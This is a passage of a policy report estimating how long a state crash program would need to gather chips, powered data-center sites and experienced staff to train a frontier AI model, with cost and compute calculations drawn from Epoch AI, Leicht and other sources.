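An AI lab uses far more compute than its largest training run requires. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough to train Grok 4 about forty times. Much of that compute goes to serving customers, most of which a state in a crash program could postpone. But several other uses are part of developing the model.

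A crash program also needs chips for the experiments that precede a large training run and for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the software strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Leicht notes that such later stages of training have become much more expensive since 2025, and that the coding agents a laboratory runs for its own researchers need chips all day. For these reasons he calls the few million dollars often quoted for training Chinese models "wildly misleading" as a guide to what a program would cost.

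Leicht's own estimate for a multinational program is about three million Blackwell-class chips over four years. Blackwell is Nvidia's successor to the H100, and each chip is worth about 2.5 H100s, so the total is about 7.5 million H100-equivalents. He expects buying the chips and putting them into reasonably secure data centers to cost $275 to 300 billion, or $92,000 to 100,000 per chip. The chip alone costs roughly $40,000. His figure includes a premium for the program's inexperience and for entering a crowded market.

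Leicht assumes that the program needs as many chips as one major American laboratory has already scheduled, but would use less of the compute for customers and more for research. He says he is no expert on chips and claims only the right order of magnitude. Even so, his estimate looks low for a race. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would reach nearly seven million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Leicht's program would reach that level only at the end of its fourth year, unless it bought newer chips as they appeared.

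Berg and Ho instead start from a budget, asking what the United States could buy if it spent the same share of its GDP on AI as it spent on the Apollo program at its peak (0.8%, or about $244 billion a year). They assume three years of such spending, with 80% of the money going to hardware and chip performance per dollar improving by 30% a year. A single 100-day training run on all the chips, in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, would then use 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A separate projection from Nvidia's sales gives 27 million H100-equivalents and a somewhat larger run, and they settle on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027.

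That estimate is for the United States, and most of it does not apply to other countries. The sales projection assumes that the United States keeps its present share of the world's AI chips and that the government merges the compute of its private companies into one project. No state behind the frontier has companies like those to merge. Berg and Ho also leave out the effect of such large orders on chip prices and the possibility of a war over Taiwan, which could stop production.

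The conversion from money to compute is still useful because it scales. At mid-2025 prices, every $10 billion a year for three years buys a 100-day run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A mid-sized rich country could pay for that and match the compute of a large late-2026 run, but only at the end of the third year. This assumes that it could still get mid-2025 prices, and the market has become much tighter since then.

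The experience of Chinese laboratories suggests that a follower needs fewer chips than these estimates imply. By Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, divided among many companies. Moonshot is therefore very unlikely to have had as many chips as OpenAI, unless it rented many abroad, yet its best model is only about three months behind the public frontier. A follower can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments, though fewer as it gets closer to the frontier. Leicht's figure is therefore a better guide to overtaking the leaders than to following them.

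### Chips that already exist

A state can start with its public supercomputers, which it can reassign within days if it is willing to stop the research running on them. But governments own few AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of AI supercomputing capacity had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's had fallen below 20%. The United States had about 75% of the total and China 15%. Germany and Japan, traditional supercomputing powers, had become marginal. JUPITER ranks fifth among the world's supercomputers, but it has less than 2% of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

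Public machines are also aging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. JUPITER uses H100s, which were released in 2022 and have now reached that age. They are still good for running downloaded models and for experiments, which a new team needs to start at once.

Renting is almost as fast for small amounts. Epoch AI's study of lead times found that cloud customers can reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips with a few hours' to a few days' notice. That is enough for a training run of about 10²⁴ FLOP, several hundred times smaller than Grok 4's. Anything larger requires a negotiated contract. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, the older of the two sites in Memphis, which has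 about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 alone could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, twice what Grok 4's training took. The rent for the full contract over that time would be up to about $4 billion.

A government could in principle sign a similar lease and have enough chips for a serious training run within weeks. The five best-equipped developers held less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there is capacity to bid for. But much of the rest is already in use, for example to choose what users see on social media, and the leading laboratories are bidding too. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Leicht budgets $25 billion for taking over public supercomputers and renting compute, which would pay for a lease like Anthropic's for about 20 months.

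A state that cannot rent enough chips may requisition those that private owners hold on its soil. However, it may not be able to control every chip on its territory. Customs records indicate where chips end up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18%, spread over all other countries, would be about 3.6 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or twice OpenAI's fleet.

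Foreigners own many of those chips. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and cloud companies put data centers wherever their customers are. A government can seize an American company's data center on its territory, but using the machines inside is harder. The company's engineers abroad may manage the software that assigns work to the chips, and they could lock the machines before officials arrive. The company could also refuse to supply spare parts and updates, and its government might retaliate. Conversely, a domestic company may own chips abroad, but the host government can stop it from using them for the program.

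Counting the chips on a country's territory can overstate how much computing power it could use in a crash program. Suppose a country has 200,000 H100-equivalents, of which foreign cloud companies own 120,000, domestic firms 50,000 and the state 30,000. If all 200,000 worked on one training run for 100 days, they could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Grok 4 took. Without the foreign-owned chips, the other 80,000 could perform less than 3 × 10²⁶. If the program began because foreign AI had been cut off, hospitals and ministries would also need some of those 80,000 to run the substitute. If they used half, the run would have 40,000 chips, a fifth of the original total, and could perform 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about a third of what Grok 3 took.

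Requisition can only supply chips already in the country, and those chips are also scattered. A large training run needs chips that constantly exchange data over very fast connections, and banks and telecom companies don't set up their machines for that. The state can use the chips for experiments where they are, or move the best ones to a single site. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. A program moving used equipment would probably struggle to match that speed, so one to three months is a reasonable estimate for requisition as a whole.

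### Buying new chips

Most of the chips for a full-scale program have to be new. Buyers spending $30 million to $1 billion wait roughly half a year for their chips, according to Epoch AI's study of lead times, which uses figures up to 2025. Meta, for example, took six months to add 10,000 chips to a research cluster.

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chips have since replaced electricity as the tightest limit on the growth of AI compute. TSMC has been running its production lines for the most advanced current AI chips near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have reserved its next generation of production through 2028, as well as all the output of a fourth plant in Arizona on which construction had not begun. Nvidia and Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips,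 reportedly asked TSMC for more and were turned down.

Memory is just as scarce. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Only Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce it in quantity, and they cut investment in 2023 and 2024, when they were losing money on memory. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, has become less of a problem since 2023, although a shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, so a newcomer with its own chip design would find little left to buy.

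The chip shortage showed no sign of easing by November 2026. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion in quarterly data center revenue, 110% more than a year earlier. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. That is five times its quarterly data center revenue, and a company would be unlikely to commit that much unless it expected demand to exceed supply for some time.

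Yet a single state's order would be small beside Nvidia's output. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, it would ship the 145,000 needed for a run the size of Grok 4 in a little over two days, and the 1.4 million needed for a run on the old trend in about three weeks. The delay for a new buyer therefore depends mostly on its place in the queue, which Nvidia can rearrange at will. In March 2026, when it was unclear whether Nvidia could sell its older H200 chips to China, it moved the production capacity reserved for them to Vera Rubin, for which American companies had placed firm orders.

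A state that offers a high price and pays in advance may still not get enough chips. TSMC reserves some capacity for customers such as Apple, at lower prices, because it expects their demand to last. A government that has never bought AI chips, and might stop when the crisis ends, is a less attractive customer. An American crash program could use emergency law to put its own orders first, but other states have no such power over Nvidia or TSMC.

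With Nvidia's help, a first large delivery could still take half a year, as in 2025. Without it, the state would have to wait for production to catch up with demand, which TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 would not happen until 2027. A program that begins now could therefore wait up to a year, plus some weeks or months for installation. A more cautious estimate is 18 months, in case memory remains short for longer.

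This assumes that the United States allows the sale. If it refuses, China is the obvious alternative, but Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, has little to offer. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad.

### Making chips at home

China's experience is the best available evidence of what a state can do when others refuse to sell it chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Since then, Huawei has built its own supply under very favorable conditions, with a huge home market, an existing chip industry and a government that treats chips as a priority.

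Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its capacity by measuring the cooling equipment on satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that it holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power.

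By the formula above, Horinger could train Grok 3 in about 143 days and Grok 4 in about 180. Both runs would take longer in practice, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of the chips' capacity unused. So a state under export controls can build a site that trains a model of early-2025 size in a reasonable time, but a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP there would take almost five years.

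The site also took 34 months to fill. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the clearing of the land to October 2023 and the opening of the first building, with 19,000 H100-equivalents, to June 2025. The site reached 81,000 in August 2026, at an estimated total cost of $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Leicht's program would buy from Nvidia and pay about half that, even at a premium.

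Even these chips relied on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled such parts in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips that year, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of what Nvidia ships. If Huawei has only Chinese memory to use, the share could stay around 1% through 2028. Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as an H100, a design now four years old.

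Smuggling of finished chips has probably helped China as much as its own factories have. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, and more than four times what a training run the size of Grok 4's needs. China accumulated these chips over several years, through a trade too large for the supplier to police completely. A smaller country that started during a crisis, with suppliers already watching, would probably get much less.

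Most other states would start further back than China did. According to Epoch AI's study of lead times, it takes four to five years to build a new cutting-edge plant and get it producing good chips in volume. Extensively upgrading an existing plant takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for machines, mainly from the Dutch company ASML. No other company makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest features. If ASML is not allowed to deliver them, spending more money will not shorten the wait. China has been developing its own machines, but Epoch AI does not expect results before 2030.

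A plant of this kind makes only processors. The state would still need high-bandwidth memory, packaging, a competitive chip design and the software to program it. TSMC is investing in plants in Japan and Germany, but hosting them would not by itself give either country its own supply of AI chips. South Korea is better placed on memory than any other state behind the frontier, but it too would need someone to make the processors.

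### Months needed for chips

The estimates below cover the time from placing orders until enough chips are ready to install or already running. They exclude the wait for buildings and electricity. The smaller target is enough chips for one training run the size of Grok 4's, plus a similar amount of computing for experiments. The larger target is a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, which would support a serious attempt to reach the current frontier.

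| Chips needed (H100-equivalents) | Supply open | Supply denied |
|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 | 6 to 12 months | 1 to 3 months if the state already controls them; otherwise 48 to 60 months or more |
| About 1.7 million | 12 to 18 months | More than 60 months |

With supply open, getting enough chips would take 6 to 18 months. The lower end requires Nvidia to give the state priority, and the upper end assumes the state waits its turn. A large lease like Anthropic's could cut the time for the smaller target to a few weeks, but a plan should not depend on finding one.

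If its chip supply were cut off, a state that already controlled enough chips could requisition them within a few months. Any other state would have to build a chip industry, and the processor plant alone would take 48 to 60 months. Upgrading an existing plant might shorten that to about 24 months, but only if ASML and the memory makers kept delivering while Nvidia could not. At present, probably no state outside the United States and China controls 300,000 H100-equivalents that it could use without a foreign company's cooperation, so at least four years is the better planning assumption.

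## Getting buildings and electricity

A fleet of 300,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's and the experiments around it, needs about 240 megawatts (MW) of electricity if the chips are new. This estimate is based on OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which had about 100,000 Blackwell chips and a little over 200 MW in December 2025, or about 2 kilowatts per chip and 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents needs about 1.4 gigawatts (GW), somewhat more than a typical nuclear power plant produces. Older chips need more power for the same work. An actual H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, according to Berg and Ho's figures, so 300,000 requisitioned H100s would need 420 MW.

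### What a site needs

Before the chips can run, the state needs land, a building, permits and a source of power. Most data centers take their power from the grid. The grid operator first has to check that the network can carry the new load, and often has to build a line or a substation. Electricity travels long distances at high voltage, so the site also needs transformers to lower the voltage to a level servers can use.

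The alternative to a grid connection is to generate electricity on site, usually with gas turbines or large gas engines. This avoids the connection queue but requires a gas supply and, in most places, an air pollution permit.

Getting power is usually the slowest part of building a data center. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove, but a hot climate adds relatively little to the cost. A 100 MW site with a total value of about $10 billion costs about $60 million more over its lifetime in a hot location than in Finland.

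### Ordinary timelines

The best comparison between countries is the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). It estimates time to power, the number of months from approval of a data center project to running chips, in ten countries. The estimates are for a hypothetical 100 MW site, which could power about 125,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate for each country is based on comparable projects, both finished and announced. Where possible, it counts the time from announcement to the first day of operation, adjusted for what was known of the country's grid. It averages one figure for sites with their own gas power and another for sites that wait for the grid. The twenty United States projects with known start dates took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 with grid power. The estimate raises these figures to 18 and 30 months,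 for an average of 24, because queues have grown and the sample probably favored large, fast projects.

They had much less evidence outside the United States. Their estimate for the Indian grid, for example, relies mainly on two projects by one company, Colt. They have moderate to high confidence in the American figure and moderate to low confidence in the rest.

| Country | Months to first running chips | Months to full 100 MW |
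|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 34 |
| United States | 24 | 36 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 46 |
| South Korea | 40 | 52 |
| Germany | 42 | 54 |

The second column adds the 12 months that the study assumes for filling the site, so it is the relevant one for a state that wants to use all its chips for one training run. Most of the other five countries need two to three years to reach first operation. Japan was not in the study, and the Emirati figure excludes the effects of the recent war with Iran.

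The figures also leave out early planning and land permits, which developers rarely disclose. Colt's experience suggests that this stage can take years. The company took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a data center of about 100 MW, while the study's method gives roughly three and a half years for Colt's Indian projects.

Commercial developers already have good reason to hurry. In the study's financial model, a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100 MW American site about $550 million, which is more than the cost of electricity prices doubling. A government can therefore do more by using its legal powers to remove whatever is holding builders up, since telling them to work faster would gain little.

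### Colossus and Abilene

xAI built the first stage of Colossus, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI puts the usual time for a project of that size at one to two years. xAI saved time on the building by using an empty factory in Memphis. It saved time on power by bringing in mobile gas generators, and it ran turbines before it had formal air permits. The site now has about 460 MW of gas turbines.

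Another state could repeat some of this. Most industrial countries have empty factories, and a government with emergency powers can waive its own pollution rules. It would have more trouble finding generators, because many other developers now want them too. It would also need contractors who know the work, and chips ready for delivery. Four months is therefore close to the minimum, and planners should allow more time.

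Abilene is a better model because it was a new building and its developers had permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say its first phase, of 147 MW, took 13 months, though they also cite an Epoch AI estimate of about 16 months from the start of construction. Texas issued the initial permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of the application. In Indiana, Amazon built a data center for Anthropic while officials were still working on the air permit, and had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months. Neither project needed emergency law. The authorities decided quickly and let the builders do several things at once, and other governments could do the same.

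### What emergency powers can change

Germany showed in 2022 how much a government can speed up permitting. It had lost most of its Russian gas and had no terminal for importing liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. Leicht points out that Germany, though known for building infrastructure slowly, then built such terminals within ten months. The pier, pipelines and power lines for the first one, at Wilhelmshaven on the North Sea, took 194 days, according to Energy Connects' *Germany launches first new floating LNG terminal in record time*.

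The legal basis was the LNG Acceleration Act, which parliament passed in ten days and which applied only to projects named in its annex, as Bird & Bird's *German LNG-Terminals* explains. Holznagel, in *Die Beschleunigung des LNG-Ausbaus*, lists the steps that it cut:

- Parliament declared the terminals necessary, so nobody had to prove the need for each one.
- Authorities skipped the environmental impact assessment if faster approval could help in a gas supply crisis.
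- They displayed the plans to the public for one week instead of four, and took objections for one week instead of two.
- They no longer had to hold a public hearing.

The shorter display and objection periods saved only four weeks in total. Most of the time saved presumably came from skipping the environmental assessment, which can require surveys in several seasons. Opponents challenged the waiver, but the Federal Administrative Court found it compatible with EU law in *Planfeststellung einer LNG-Anbindungsleitung* (2023).

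Not every terminal was built quickly under the Act. The regional authority also waived the assessment for a second Wilhelmshaven site, according to NLWKN's *Vermerk zur Gewährung der Ausnahme*, but the operator did not commission the Wilhelmshaven 2 terminal until May 2025, almost three years after the Act came into force (PortNews, 2025). Unlike a data center, the first terminal used an existing ship for its most complicated part, so Germany only had to build the pier and the connections.

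A similar law for data centers would speed up permitting, but Germany's 42 months have more to do with its congested grid, so the government there would have to decide who gets connected first. Officials in the Emirates can tell state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, and other governments could take that authority in an emergency. The queue may also be much shorter than it looks. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data center requests for power disappear when developers have to pay to stay in line.

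A crash program could also accept a less reliable supply than a commercial data center would. The International Energy Agency has calculated that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 GW of new data centers if those centers reduced their demand 1% of the time. This arrangement suits training quite well, because a run can stop during a cold evening and resume from a saved copy. France has identified four sites beside power stations where it expects to connect data centers almost immediately.

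### What decrees cannot hurry

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and all three have orders for years ahead. Jaffe (2026) put the backlog in August at 116 GW for GE Vernova of the United States, 69 GW for Siemens Energy of Germany and 35 GW for Mitsubishi of Japan. GE Vernova was already reserving deliveries for 2031. Siemens Energy's customers wait three years or more, according to *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026). A Mitsubishi executive told S&P Global that delivery times across the industry had reached five years and that annual demand had passed 100 GW, compared with an average of 30 GW in the decade before the pandemic.

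Political pressure has not shortened the queue much. In January 2026 GE Vernova was in frequent talks with the Trump administration about making more turbines. It had already raised production several times in 16 months and was still sold out through 2028 (Bloomberg, *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines*, 2026). The company expected to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter and plans to reach 30 GW in 2030 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026).

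But one program's order would be small relative to production, as it is with chips. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova makes 1.4 GW of turbines in less than four weeks. Germany and Japan also each have a domestic turbine maker, which they could require to serve the program first. Other customers would wait longer, and foreign ones would probably complain, but the program could receive a turbine already in production for someone else within months.

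States without a turbine maker can look for smaller turbines and engines. American developers typically need one to two years to get this kind of on-site power. Some have turned to used machines, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*.

Large transformers are a similar problem, with fewer ways around it. Waiting times have risen in four years from about six months to more than two years (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*), and some orders take up to five years. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the shortage to last through 2030. Factories need special steel and skilled manual labor, and each utility orders to its own specifications, which also makes it hard for a government to keep a useful reserve. Even the bushings, the insulated fittings that carry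 current into the transformer, take about two years to arrive (Patel, 2026, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*).

The delay from a shortage of skilled workers is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's lead times exclude worker training, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention only a potential shortage of data center engineers. A state can move electricians and engineers from other building projects, but those projects will then fall behind. It cannot train many new high-voltage specialists in a one- or two-year program, so it should plan around the people it already has or can hire abroad.

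### Finding 5 to 6 gigawatts

Leicht's program of three million Blackwell chips needs 5 to 6 GW, about as much as New York City uses on average. At 5.5 GW around the clock, it would use about 48 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year:

5.5 GW × 8,760 hours ≈ 48,000 GWh = 48 TWh

For the United States this is a minor load, less than half a percent of its roughly 1,250 GW of generating capacity. The Gulf countries together produced just over 800 TWh of electricity in 2023, so it would take 6% of their output. It would take almost 10% of the output of a country that generates 500 TWh a year, roughly Germany's level. For such a country, output is a better measure than capacity, because wind and solar plants produce far less over a year than their capacity suggests.

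The quickest way for the state to get this much electricity is to take it from a large user, such as an aluminum smelter. Smelting takes about 14 megawatt-hours per ton, so a smelter that makes 250,000 tons a year draws about 400 MW. Closing it would free enough power to run 300,000 H100-equivalents, with 160 MW left over. The program would also get the smelter's grid connection and at least some of its transformers, which otherwise take the longest to obtain. The state would lose the metal and have to compensate the owner and the workers. Leicht suggests a gentler option: building in areas of Germany and perhaps Britain where heavy industry has already gone but the power lines remain.

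Power from smelters will not be enough for the larger targets. A fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents would need the power of three or four smelters, and Leicht's program would need that of about fourteen, which is more than most countries have. Berg and Ho face a similar problem with a 7.4 GW American project and propose taking power from nearby plants. If the government expanded the Abilene site that far beyond its existing plans, the expansion would need only about 2% of the generating capacity in Texas. Few other grids are large enough to divert several gigawatts to one site.

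New power plants would come late, since the largest American ones have taken two to six years to build. Berg and Ho cite Egypt, where Siemens built three enormous gas plants in about three years, as evidence that a determined government can build faster. But that was in the 2010s, when turbine makers were short of orders. If no single site is large enough, the state has to spread the chips over several.

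### Training across several sites

Experiments are easy to spread, because each one can run on its own. So is much of reinforcement learning, because copies of the model at different sites can attempt problems separately. A single large training run is harder to divide. Each site has a copy of the model and works through different data, and after every step the sites exchange corrections to all the parameters so that the copies stay identical. The chips may have to wait during the exchange:

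**share of time lost = exchange time / (exchange time + computing time)**

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each correction takes two bytes. Every training step produces 16 terabits of corrections. If a step needs 10 seconds of computing and the link between two sites carries 10 terabits a second, sending the corrections takes 1.6 seconds and the sites lose 14% of their time. A training run that would take 100 days without this delay takes 116. With a link of 1 terabit a second, the sites would lose 62% of their time and the run would take 260 days.

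A pair of modern optical fibers can carry more than 10 terabits a second, so a government that can reserve lines on its national network should be able to keep the loss small. Software can reduce the loss further by sending some corrections while the chips are still computing. Distance matters little, since a signal crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about five milliseconds.

If the state has only slow links, the sites can exchange corrections every few hundred steps instead of every step. This greatly reduces traffic, but the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the model learns somewhat less from the same compute. In either case, a failure at one site can hold up the others. A sensible program would put the main run on its two or three largest sites and run experiments on the smaller ones.

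### Months needed for powered sites

The estimates below measure the time from the order to start until all the chips in a fleet have power. They assume the chips are Blackwells and arrive on time.

| Fleet (H100-equivalents) | Power needed | Ordinary conditions | Emergency conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 | 240 MW | 34 to 54 months | 6 to 18 months |
| About 1.7 million | 1.4 GW | 36 to 60 months | 18 to 30 months |

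For the smaller fleet, the ordinary range is the Carnegie range for a full 100 MW site, assuming the state builds two or three such sites at once. Early planning would take additional time. For the larger fleet, the upper end is based on Meta's Hyperion data center, which Epoch AI expected to take four to five years to pass 1.5 GW.

To house and power the smaller fleet within six months in an emergency, a state needs an empty building with a strong grid connection, or generators that it can seize or buy at once. Three sites like the one in Indiana, built in parallel at the same pace, would power the larger fleet in eighteen months. A state that has to order large transformers should expect to take closer to 30 months.

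A state that can buy chips freely would receive the larger fleet in 12 to 18 months, so it would probably wait longer for electricity than for chips. It should therefore secure sites first, even before it knows which chips it will get.

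## Getting people and know-how

A state that has chips in a powered building still needs people who can use them to train a frontier model. The basic algorithms are public, and good universities teach them. A new laboratory mainly lacks the practical knowledge that the leading companies have built up by training one large model after another.

### What a new laboratory lacks

The leading companies no longer publish most of their methods and guard them closely. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks a rival could gain a good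 deal from what it knows.

Some of the missing knowledge is engineering. In 2024 Meta described 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Unexpected faults, mostly in the hardware, stopped the run 419 times, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 145,000 H100s, enough to train Grok 4 in 100 days, would stop every 21 minutes. The cost depends on how fast the team can restart it:

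**share of time lost = restart time / (restart time + time between faults)**

If each restart takes 10 minutes, the run loses 32% of its time and takes 148 days instead of 100. Cutting restarts to two minutes reduces the loss to 9% and the run to 110 days. Experienced teams have software that detects failing chips early and resumes from a recent copy without waiting for a person. This is hard to learn on a small machine, because at the same fault rate 300 chips would produce only about one fault a week.

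Judgment about experiments is harder to describe and probably harder to replace. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, or make its training unstable. Researchers who have seen this happen often waste less compute on ideas that will fail. Leicht calls this judgment "research taste" and would choose a program's leaders largely for it.

The experiments also take time, because the results of each round determine what to try in the next. A simple plan for one model might look like this:

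| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Eight rounds of experiments, each with 1 week to prepare, 1.5 to run and 0.5 to interpret | 24 |
| Main training run of 100 days | 14 |
| Reinforcement learning and testing | 8 |
| Total | 46 |

The durations are illustrative, but the structure is realistic. With twice as many chips, the team can test twice as many ideas in each round, but it still has to finish one round before planning the next. The full cycle takes 46 weeks, or about 11 months. If the first model disappoints and the team has to repeat the cycle, the total is about 21 months.

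### Hiring people who have done it

The quickest way to get this knowledge is to hire people who already have it. Leicht describes hiring from frontier laboratories as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. Researchers at the American companies change employers often and take their working practices with them, so few secrets last long. He therefore wants most of the program's engineers to come from those laboratories.

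He estimates the cost over four years at about $65 billion, a little over an eighth of his total budget. The last column below converts his figures to cost per person per year.

| Group | People | Leicht's estimate | Implied pay per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | about 7 | $2.5 billion | $89 million |
| Senior researchers | about 150 | $10 billion | $17 million |
| Technical staff | about 3,000 | $40 billion | $3.3 million |
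| Compensation for shares that recruits give up by leaving | | $10 billion | |

The second row does not match Leicht's assumptions. He has the senior researchers earning $5 to 8 million a year, so 150 of them would cost $3 to 4.8 billion over four years, less than half of what he budgets. Correcting this lowers the total to about $56 billion. The pay of the 3,000 technical staff affects the total far more. He sets it so high because the program would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. At $1 million a year each, the staff would cost $12 billion and the total would be about $28 billion.

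Finding the people is a bigger problem than paying them. Leicht puts the staff of a frontier laboratory in the mid-thousands. If the three leading laboratories have 5,000 each, his program would need the equivalent of a fifth of their combined workforce, which includes salespeople and lawyers. A government can order its own engineers to join the program, but not researchers in San Francisco. It could more realistically hope to recruit a few dozen experienced people, perhaps a few hundred, to teach everyone else. Even one person who has seen a method work can save a team months of trying alternatives.

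Leicht would recruit respected leaders first and let them persuade others, because researchers judge a project by who runs it. He would also buy out roughly half of the AI sector in the participating countries for about $25 billion, but would not build the program around any of its companies. He says top researchers see firms like France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere as failed players. That may be true of the people he most wants to attract, but Mistral's engineers have trained large models and could start on the first day. For a state that only needs a substitute for a foreign service, they are a better core team than top researchers who may arrive a year later.

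Hiring may also become less effective, and a recruit in 2028 might bring less know-how than one in 2026. Leicht expects laboratories to compartmentalize their work more, so that each employee knows less of the whole. As AI agents take over more of the work, researchers will also have less reason to tell one another how things are done.

### How many researchers could come home

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* is more hopeful about talent. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. It suggests that a group of such countries could "call home" a large share of the leading researchers by offering good salaries, large computers and an inspiring purpose.

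The memo's figure is based on the biographies of the 100 most-cited people whose Google Scholar profiles had the label "machine learning" on October 25, 2025. It includes anyone who worked outside the two countries or originally came from elsewhere. A French researcher who moved to California twenty years ago and has no plans to return would therefore be one of the 87.

Citations are also a poor measure of the experience a crash program needs. They build up over decades and favor the inventors of widely used methods, some of whom have never managed a large training run. An engineer who has kept 100,000 chips running since 2024 has probably published little about the work because their employer forbids it. On Google Scholar, researchers choose their own labels, and many people at frontier laboratories have no profile.

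Moreover, the 87 are spread across all the other countries, so a single state could appeal to only a few of them, and several might already live there. The figure does show that citizenship would not prevent a broad coalition from recruiting well. A planner would learn more from a list of the state's own citizens who have helped train a frontier model in the past two years, with an estimate of how many would move. Japan or Germany could compile such a list in a few weeks by asking its expatriates.

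The memo's other evidence is that Meta struggled to reach the frontier despite plenty of compute and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. DeepSeek, by contrast, hired mostly young graduates of Chinese universities, few of whom had worked at an American laboratory, and still came close to the frontier. A state can therefore rebuild much of the missing knowledge at home if it has strong graduates and lets them learn by trial and error on a large computing cluster.

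### Starting from an open-weight model

An open-weight model gives a new team a working product on the first day. Its developer usually also publishes a description of the design, which saves the team from testing many alternatives. The team can run the model as a coding agent, use it to write and grade practice problems, and train it further on the team's own data.

This shortens the 46-week plan if the state keeps the downloaded model as its base. It can then skip the main training run and, say, half of the experiments. That leaves four three-week rounds of experiments and eight weeks of reinforcement learning and testing, or 20 weeks in total. The resulting model should be better than the original at whatever the team trained it for.

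The team would still not know how to make the base model. Developers almost always withhold their data recipe and failed experiments, and they tend to withhold their practice problems for reinforcement learning, which are expensive to make. *A Blueprint* notes that most of the data for frontier models is on the public internet, but that expert labeling and annotation is the most expensive part and usually private. A team that wants a larger model, or one with a different design, has to start from scratch without most of these things.

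Licenses are a smaller obstacle. Meta's Llama license, for example, prohibits most military uses. A government in an emergency would probably ignore such a clause, though its companies might hesitate.

### Distillation

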